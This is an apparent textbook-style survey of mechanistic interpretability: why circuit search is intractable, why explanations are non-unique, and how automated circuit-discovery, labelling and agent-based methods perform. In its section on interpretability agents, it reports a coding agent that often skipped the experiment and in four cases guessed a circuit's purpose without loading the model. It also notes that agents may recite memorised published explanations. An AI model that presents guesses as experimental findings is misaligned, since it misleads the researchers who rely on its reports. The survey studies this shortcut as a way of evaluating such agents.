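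Testing every subset of a model's components is infeasible, even for a small model. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), which form $2^{144} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years. Chinchilla has 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers in total, and the number of possible subsets has 1,566 digits.

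But a huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A list of 144 names has more possible orders than 144 heads have subsets, yet a computer can sort it instantly. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examined for networks made entirely of MLP layers.

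Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The problems marked "intractable" below have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

| What the search has to find | Result |
|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the model's output on its own | Intractable |
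| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable |
| A limited number of neurons that, when patched, produce another input's output | Intractable |
| A limited number of neurons that include at least one from every sufficient circuit | Intractable |
| The number of sufficient circuits | Intractable |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron that it can't do without | Tractable |
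| Neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another | Tractable |

The sufficient circuits in the table only have to work on one given input. Finding a circuit that works on every possible input is harder, because even checking that a proposed circuit does so can take too long. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits pass tests on one dataset and fail on others. Keeping the network shallow or the circuit small doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Even a group of just five neurons can be chosen from 10,000 in about $8 \times 10^{17}$ ways. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size, either.

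These worst-case proofs show that every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but those networks may be very different from the ones that training produces. Satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle, are also intractable in the worst case, yet existing software solves many of them in practice. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers could translate several of the circuit searches into satisfiability problems and use that software. Because existing search methods have had mixed results, they doubt that trained networks are easy cases, but they don't rule it out.

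The proofs about approximation cover searches that may return a slightly larger circuit or occasionally fail, but not searches for a circuit that only roughly reproduces the model's output. Researchers usually accept rough reproduction, such as 80% of the model's performance, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard such circuits are to find.

For many purposes, the smallest circuit isn't necessary. One can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the right output and contains at least one neuron that it needs, though it may contain many that it doesn't. This takes at most one run of the model per neuron. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that practical search algorithms succeed because they solve easier problems of this kind. The difficulty of the search therefore rules out a general guarantee of finding the smallest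 circuit, but it doesn't rule out finding useful ones. Searching is also easier if a network contains many suitable circuits, but that creates a different problem.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

Researchers normally accept a circuit as an explanation of a behaviour if the circuit reproduces that behaviour. They accept an algorithm as an explanation if interventions on the model have the effects the algorithm predicts. If several incompatible explanations pass these tests perfectly, the tests can't show which one the network uses.

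In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough for them to check every candidate. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), these were MLPs trained on Boolean functions. The researchers found several circuits that made no errors, and several logical interpretations of a single circuit. They also searched the network for the variables of candidate algorithms. Several algorithms matched the same network perfectly, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

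One circuit can have two interpretations, and its activations alone don't determine which is right. Suppose a neuron's output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" means true, the neuron computes "A and B". If "high" means false, it computes "A or B", because its output is false only when both inputs are false.

Language models have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 chooses the right one of two names to complete a sentence. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Each circuit favoured the right name in every test sentence, even with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. In a series of 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

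Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the score for the right answer, many different subsets of connections will have nearly the same total. For example, 20 connections that each contribute between 0 and 1 have about a million subsets, and every total lies between 0 and 20. If we divide this range into 2,000 steps of 0.01, the average step contains more than 500 subsets. With 40 connections there are about a trillion subsets, but the range only doubles, so the average step contains about 275 million.

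However, the test was lenient, because a circuit only had to rank one name above the other. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared this kind of requirement with a stricter one, in which the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Under the stricter requirement, the lowest overlap between circuits from different runs rose from 6% to 34%. When the researchers removed one of the two nearly separate circuits, the rest of the model did no better than chance, even though it still contained more than nine-tenths of the other circuit's connections, so the two are not simply spare copies of each other.

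*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested groups of 12 neurons, few enough to try all 4,096 subsets. The experiments used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "France". In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the change.

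Such alternatives appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

More demanding tests can rule out some of the alternatives. Suppose a model has two pathways, each of which can produce the answer alone. A preference for the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between them. But ablating each pathway separately and then both together shows that the model has two, because it still produces the answer when either one is removed but not when both are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends targeted interventions when several mechanisms are each sufficient.

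In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed important for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect. Only the replacement test showed that the neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal, with no sign of information about the particular question.

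Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable if competing explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter, but they may not. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work in which different circuits carried out the same computation, but reports that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable. An inspector with two such circuits may get conflicting predictions about an untested situation and would still need to know which to believe.

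### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and check whether the network carries it out. The usual framework for this is causal abstraction. For the task of completing a sentence with a name, the algorithm might have one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. It then outputs the name of the other person. A test has three steps:

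1. A reversible function, the alignment map, converts the activations at some layer into new numbers, a few of which are supposed to represent the variable.
2. Researchers replace those few with the numbers from a sentence in which the giver's position is different.
3. They convert everything back into activations and let the model finish.

If the algorithm describes the model, the model should now output the other name. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

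Causal abstraction puts no limit on how complicated the alignment map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test far too easy. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as is true of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
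- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map under which it matches the network perfectly. The proof relies on the activations identifying the input exactly. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore determine the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do and produce activations that lead to that output. Researchers would then credit the network with computation that the map performs.

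Maps of this kind can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used an eight-layer neural network as the map for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The match was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even at the start, when the model had random weights and couldn't do the task.

When the map could only rotate the activations, however, it came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and its scores roughly followed the model's performance. A rotation can separate directions that already represent something, but it can't do much computation. This restriction therefore makes the test informative if concepts are linear directions, or at least occupy flat subspaces that a rotation can isolate. Dictionaries and attribution graphs depend on a similar assumption.

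A rotation may miss a concept that the model represents in a more complicated way, but a map flexible enough to find that concept may match anything. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers the best reply. It compares the proof with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object carries out any computation if computation is defined loosely enough. The paper accepts that a network may implement every algorithm in this minimal sense, but holds that a good explanation must also predict the network's behavior in new cases. For example, an algorithm for deciding whether a price falls between two numbers should still describe the model when the currency changes.

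One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. A flexible map trained on sentences with one set of names scored poorly on sentences with different names. But flexible maps for untrained models had passed tests on new sentences with familiar names. The new cases therefore have to differ from the training cases in some way that the algorithm treats as irrelevant.

### How many features there could be

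Even if every concept is a linear direction, the number of concepts could be enormous. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, $n$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the number as $e^{\Omega(\varepsilon^2 n)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest overlap allowed between any two directions and $\Omega$ omits a constant factor.

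A short argument gives a usable version of this formula. Choose $M$ vectors at random, with every coordinate equal to $1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/2}$. There are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than $M^2 e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/2}$. If $M$ is no larger than

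$$e^{\varepsilon^2 n/4}$$

this expected number is below 1, so at least one choice of vectors has no such pairs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every pair is within about 6 degrees of perpendicular. The formula then guarantees room for 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, 784 million in 8,192 dimensions and $6 \times 10^{17}$ in 16,384 dimensions. Each doubling of the width squares the number.

This is the amount of room, not the number of features a model actually has. A model also has to read its features, and the interference adds up when several are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions $d$ are enough to store $m$ features, with up to $k$ active at once, if a linear probe must be able to read each one:

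$$d = O(k^2 \log m)$$

They also proved that nearly this many are necessary. The $k^2$ arises because keeping the total interference below $\varepsilon$ requires each overlap to be below about $\varepsilon/k$, and the formula for the number of directions squares the overlap. With a non-linear method of reading features, the number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to $k$.

A model could therefore store features that linear probes can't reliably read. Adding a threshold to the probe, as cross-layer transcoders do, doesn't help much. These bounds are for the worst case, in which all the interference pushes the same way. Normally, some of it would cancel out.

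Using features in a computation takes even more neurons than representing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, $n$ neurons can compute at most $O(n^2/\log n)$ features. Doubling the number of neurons therefore roughly quadruples this limit instead of squaring it. For 10,000 neurons, $n^2/\log n$ is about 11 million, though the formula omits a constant that could change this considerably. The exponential count thus greatly exaggerates how many features can take part in circuits, but millions would still be far too many for people to study one by one.

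Researchers cannot use any of these limits to determine when they have found every feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish the number of features a model can represent, read together or compute from the number in a dictionary, which researchers choose when they train it. The 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's dictionary are therefore not an estimate of how many the model has. The geometry of real features may also be less uniform than these calculations assume. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that features for related concepts overlap in meaningful ways, and some researchers doubt that models rely on superposition as heavily as the hypothesis suggests.

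### Which limits grow with model size

The time needed to search for circuits and the number of features a model can represent both grow quickly with model size. Each added component doubles the number of possible circuits, but a fixed group of twelve neurons has 4,096 subsets in a model of any size. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for a given input, the time needed to check whether a group is dispensable rises steeply only with the size of the group. Researchers who already suspect a small group of neurons can therefore avoid much of the growth in search time.

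Non-uniqueness and triviality already affect small models. Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations in toy networks, and Sutter and colleagues matched their algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-uniqueness probably gets worse in larger models, because more subsets of connections can have nearly the same total effect. Triviality depends much more on how flexible the alignment map is than on model size. Faster searches would not solve either problem, because they would only produce more explanations that pass the same tests.

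## Controlled tests of automated circuit discovery

If several circuits pass the same tests, the best way to test a search method is on a model whose circuit researchers already know. One such model is GPT-2 Small, in which researchers have worked out a few circuits by hand. A compiler called Tracr produces others by converting short programs into the weights of tiny transformers, so the circuit follows from the program. InterpBench provides 86 small transformers trained to use specified circuits, with weights more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's are. All of these models are small by current standards, so researchers usually test whether a method is accurate and whether it runs on a large model in separate experiments.

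### Testing edges one at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divide the search for a circuit into three jobs. Researchers choose a behaviour, along with prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it. They decide which parts to analyse, such as attention heads and MLP layers. Then they patch connections until only the important ones remain. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), does the patching:

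1. Begin at the output and take one of the edges leading into it.
2. Replace what this edge carries with its activation from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further the model's predictions have moved from those of the intact model. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Do the same for the other incoming edges, then work back through the model towards the input.

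For sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges. Earlier manual work had already found all 68, and they covered all five component types in the known circuit.

The results depended heavily on the settings. ACDC did poorly on two Tracr models when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. It also tended to miss heads that lower the logit of the correct answer. Conmy and colleagues caution that the circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones, so an algorithm that disagrees with one may be right.

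### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the model once per edge. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. If $L$ is the quantity of interest, such as a logit difference, and an edge carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the original prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, then

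$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{\text{clean}}}$$

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the activations for every edge, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes. Patching each edge of GPT-2 Small separately would take 32,000 forward passes, which is 8,000 times as much compute. For a 13-billion-parameter model with 3.88 million edges, it would take nearly a million times as much.

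Attribution patching's estimates are rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. Even so, the method recovered the manually identified circuits better than ACDC did on average.

However, a circuit can include most of the right components and still fail because it lacks a single crucial edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that the smallest attribution-patching circuit containing at least 90% of the components in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

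Gradient-based estimates are inaccurate when the effect of a change isn't proportional to its size. Suppose $L$ rises one-for-one with an edge's activation up to 1.2 and then stays flat. The activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would lower $L$ by 1.2, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient at several points between the two values. At 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, the gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the correct effect of −1.2.

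Researchers can vary either the input embeddings or the activations inside the model. With five steps, varying the inputs takes about five times as much compute as ordinary attribution patching. Varying the activations repeats those steps at each layer, so a 32-layer model needs about 160 steps.

### Learning which edges to keep

Scores for single edges can miss how edges work together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead train a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 for every edge. Component $i$ then receives

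$$\sum_j \left[ z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right]$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the original prompt and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted one. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts all the $z_{ji}$ together to match the intact model's predictions with as few edges as possible, and the software finally rounds each one to 0 or 1. This takes many forward and backward passes, as well as extra memory for keeping the components' outputs separate.

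On a varied version of the name-completion task, edge pruning found a circuit in GPT-2 Small that was as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly.

Bhaskar and colleagues then ran it on CodeLlama-13B, with prompts that asked the model to evaluate logical expressions. One circuit came from prompts with instructions and another from prompts with worked examples. Each kept no more than 0.04% of the edges, or about 1,550, and matched the full model's performance. The two circuits shared 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each also worked well on the other kind of prompt. This is good evidence that the two settings rely on some of the same components. But nobody knows the true circuit in CodeLlama, so these circuits can't be checked against it.

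### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods under the same conditions. Its tasks are completing a sentence with a name, adding and subtracting two-digit numbers, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering an easy and a challenging set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

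For each method, Mueller and colleagues built circuits of many sizes. They measured faithfulness $f$ as the share of the intact model's logit difference that a circuit recovers. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges, the method's average distance from perfect faithfulness is

$$\int_0^1 \left| 1 - f(C_k) \right| dk$$

Lower is better, as in these selected results:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen 0.5B | Names, Llama 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 8B |
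|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average across all the tasks. On Qwen, patching each edge exactly did much worse than approximating the patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer prompts, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

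They also trained a small model with a known circuit for the name task. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a true edge above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Integrated gradients on the activations scored 0.81, ordinary attribution patching 0.73, integrated gradients on the inputs 0.71, and patching each edge only 0.28. The method that best preserved behaviour on average was not the best at finding the true edges, though this was tested on only one small model.

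The distance measure is also a poor guide to how well a method finds circuits small enough for people to read. It gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the score. A circuit with 1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small still has 320 edges, but if all of a method's circuits smaller than that failed completely, its score would worsen by only about 0.01.

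A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate an intermediate variable, such as the position of the correct option. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw dimensions of the activations. The best method learned directions using the variable's correct values.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. One team combined the scores of several existing methods. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Both approaches made gains, but the combined method has results only for the two smallest models. The filtering method did well on most tasks but worse than ordinary attribution patching on the colour questions with Llama, scoring 0.45 against 0.09, where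 lower is better. No reported entry covers the challenging science questions.

### Proposals for larger models

Two proposals from 2026 are meant for models or dictionaries too large for the older methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitLasso, which finds circuits without patching. It records activations on many prompts and predicts each later activation as a weighted sum of earlier ones, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The remaining weights are the edges of the circuit.

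On 16 synthetic InterpBench models and one trained for the name task, its circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for integrated gradients. It took 16 seconds per model instead of 49. Yin and colleagues also used models with up to 9 billion parameters, but for the simpler job of finding features in a single layer that carry information about gender, so that a classifier could predict people's professions without that information. They had no known circuit to compare with, and people still had to pick out the gender features by hand, which the reported running times exclude.

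CircuitLasso finds correlations, which may not be causal. In GPT-2 Small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and suspect that the two features merely occur together in the data.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports results for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Uddin and colleagues group the features of an attribution graph into clusters, then use a second neural network to predict which clusters belong to the circuit. For modular arithmetic in Llama-70B, their circuit has 347 nodes and 8,923 edges and keeps 82% of the model's accuracy. The circuit omits attention, and they doubt that people could interpret one this large.

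The evidence that these circuits are correct is weak. The main reference is an "exhaustive" search on GPT-2 Small, which took four hours and found a circuit of 47 nodes. GPT-2 Small has far too many subsets of components to test them all, so the search must have been restricted in some way. Uddin and colleagues also measure a circuit's accuracy relative to the full model's, but don't report the full model's accuracy. Mueller and colleagues measured GPT-2 Small's accuracy on ordinary two-digit addition as 0.00. The 70-billion-parameter result shows that the software can process a model of that size, but gives little reason to trust the circuit.

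### Explaining the parts automatically

After a search finds a circuit's components, someone still has to work out what they do. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling that Ameisen and colleagues did by hand. For each neuron in a graph, it measures which input tokens drive the neuron and which outputs the neuron promotes. It then groups neurons with similar measurements, and a language model describes each group. A second language model tries to predict the measurements from the description alone.

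Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about state capitals, using eight groups that people had already labelled. For the inputs that drive a group, predictions from the software's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true measurements, compared with 0.78 for the human labels. For the outputs, the correlations were 0.81 for the software and 0.65 for the human labels. The software had an advantage because it generated several descriptions and kept the one with the best score. A good score also doesn't show that a description would hold for prompts on other subjects.

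In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) run a few related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and record where each feature is most active. Fixed rules then assign the feature a role and a name. To test the labels causally, the researchers suppress the features for one state, amplify those for another, and check whether the model names the second state's capital.

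When the researchers tried to change the answer for each of 49 states to Austin, the automatic groups worked for 40 states and the human-labelled Texas groups worked for 38. Random sets of the same number of features from the same layers never worked. This is strong evidence that the labels pick out features that can control the answer. However, the interventions were strong, and the researchers counted a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked. Across all pairs of entities, the success rate was 73% for state capitals, which the researchers had used to develop the rules, 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters.

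### Agents that explain circuits

A language model agent can also plan its own experiments. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes HYVE, an agent that studies one component of a known circuit at a time. HYVE observes the component's activations, proposes what the component does, and writes and runs code to test the idea. If the test refutes the idea, HYVE tries again, up to three times. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a similar loop to describe individual features.

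Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. Because each circuit comes from a short program, they could compare HYVE's explanations with what each component does. Two language models graded the written explanations, and the lower grade counted.

| Model running HYVE | Role category | Component description | Purpose of whole circuit | Code that ran without errors |
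|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The category scores look high partly because there are only five categories, and always choosing the most common one would score 0.44. The descriptions are a harder test, and every model averaged below 0.6 on them.

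In a sample that people checked, the three stronger models nearly always proposed ideas that fitted their observations. Most failures came later, when the models tested those ideas. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed, often because of ordinary programming errors such as arrays with the wrong shape. Claude's code was more reliable, but its experiments were less likely to test the whole idea.

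An agent can also give the right answer without doing the experiment. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HYVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the circuits' purposes as accurately as HYVE did with the same underlying language model. But it intervened on the model being studied in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed the purpose from the example inputs and outputs without loading that model.

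An agent may also explain a well-known circuit by remembering the published explanation from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that tests based on replicating published work can hide this memorisation. Khan and colleagues therefore excluded the name-completion circuit. They also tried HYVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, which other researchers had published after the reported training cutoffs of the models running HYVE. Claude explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly. Gemini, which had been best at identifying the purposes of the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that correlate with the answer for causes of it. One circuit is too little to rank the models, but Gemini's result shows that a good score on small synthetic circuits may not carry over to an ordinary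 language model.

### Self-repair

Ablation can mislead both researchers and automated methods when other parts of the model compensate for the ablated component, as some attention heads do in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same compensation during factual recall.

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer. When researchers ablate it, later heads add 1.5 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.5. A search that ranks components by the effect of ablating them would underestimate the head's contribution to the intact model by a factor of four. It might then drop the head and keep a less important one.

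*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair across model sizes and families, especially for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some indication of a head's importance. Cutting a single edge should cause less compensation than ablating a whole head, because the later heads still receive the head's output through their own edges. A better check is to compare a component's direct contribution in the intact model with the effect of ablating it. A large gap suggests that something else has compensated.

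### Networks with nothing to find

If a method finds a convincing circuit in a network that can't do the task, it isn't finding the mechanism that performs the task. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running several methods on "reset" versions of trained networks, which can't do the task. All the methods worked better on the trained networks, but some of the alternatives to ACDC also found circuits that partly reproduced the reset networks' outputs, especially when those methods replaced activations with zeros.

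Dictionaries have a similar problem. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features could score similarly to features from trained transformers on interpretability and reconstruction. This can happen because even a random network's activations depend on its input. A feature can respond reliably to one word, and a language model can label it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about that word.

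Any automated pipeline should therefore produce worse results on a random network than on a trained one, which researchers can easily check. Interventions like Birardi and Paulo's are also useful tests, because if intervening on labelled features changes an answer as predicted, those features must have some connection to how the model produces it.

### What people still have to do

Automation has removed most of the work of finding candidate edges. It has also made labelling much faster, since rules like Birardi and Paulo's can replace reading each graph by hand. People still choose the behaviour, the corrupted prompts and the measure of success, and ACDC's failures on the Tracr models show how much these choices can matter.

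Checking the explanations is the harder job, and automation increases the number that need checking. Suppose an agent assigns the right category to 79% of components, as Claude did. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all ten components of a circuit right is $0.79^{10}$, or about 9%. Unless something marks the wrong ones, a reviewer has to check all ten. For this reason, Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to human reviewers.

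Better models should write fewer broken programs, so some of the checking will take less work too. But researchers can measure an agent's error rate only where they know the right answer, which currently means small synthetic circuits and a few that people have analysed by hand. For large models, the main limit is now verifying circuits rather than finding them, and generating more candidates will not help without better ways to tell which are right.

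## Evidence that neurons in large models can be read directly

Explanations built on a dictionary are hard to check partly because the dictionary is separate from the model and has to be trained, and whatever it fails to reconstruct goes into error nodes that nobody can read. Neurons, by contrast, are already in the model, and their contributions add up exactly to each MLP layer's output. Most interpretability researchers gave up on neurons because they seemed unreadable, but several studies from 2026 suggest that this was premature.

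The older evidence was discouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a one-layer language model. The model's own neurons were harder to read than these features. The median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and helped write *Zoom In*, now thinks these poor results were largely due to the tools.

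In recent models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, a neuron's activation is

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^{\top}x)\,(u^{\top}x)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream and $g$ and $u$ are vectors fixed by training. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when it is large, so the first factor works as a gate. The layer then adds $h\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is a third fixed vector. Since $h$ can be positive or negative, a neuron can either add $w$ or subtract it. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's poles and often describe them separately.

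### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies of circuits were wrong to compare dictionary features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which those studies called "neurons". Each coordinate mixes contributions from thousands of neurons, and nothing in the architecture encourages it to mean anything on its own. The activations $h$ are a better candidate because the gate acts on each one separately. When Arora and colleagues used these activations instead, their circuits became about 100 times smaller.

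They also switched from integrated gradients to RelP to estimate each neuron's importance. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes in their setup and can be noisy in deep models, while RelP takes one pass. RelP freezes attention weights, normalisation and the curved part of SiLU at their values on the prompt, so the only nonlinearity left is the product of the neuron's two factors. If the factors are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves these scores so that they add up to 6.

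The main test was subject-verb agreement: after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences of each type to choose the neurons and 40 more to test them. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, a circuit of roughly 200 was enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb when all the other neurons were set to their average activations. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features needed to be about as large. Results from two Gemma 2 models were consistent with these.

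These circuits are small only in their number of neurons. The test left every attention head in place, so it doesn't show how information moves from "athlete" to the verb. When the researchers also selected the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the model answered the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Strengthening or suppressing the neurons in a group changed the model's top answer as expected for five of the six groups. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

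A different kind of unit in a different model gave the same outline, which is encouraging. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and their diagram shows only 23 of the 257 neurons. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, which is one reason they built ADAG to group and label them automatically.

### An old image model, retrained

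Cammarata makes a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026. He argues that the field misread its best-known examples of tangled neurons. These came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image model, and include the neuron from *Zoom In* that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now says that it detects a V shape, which both have. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, pointed fox faces and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, while round objects suppress it.

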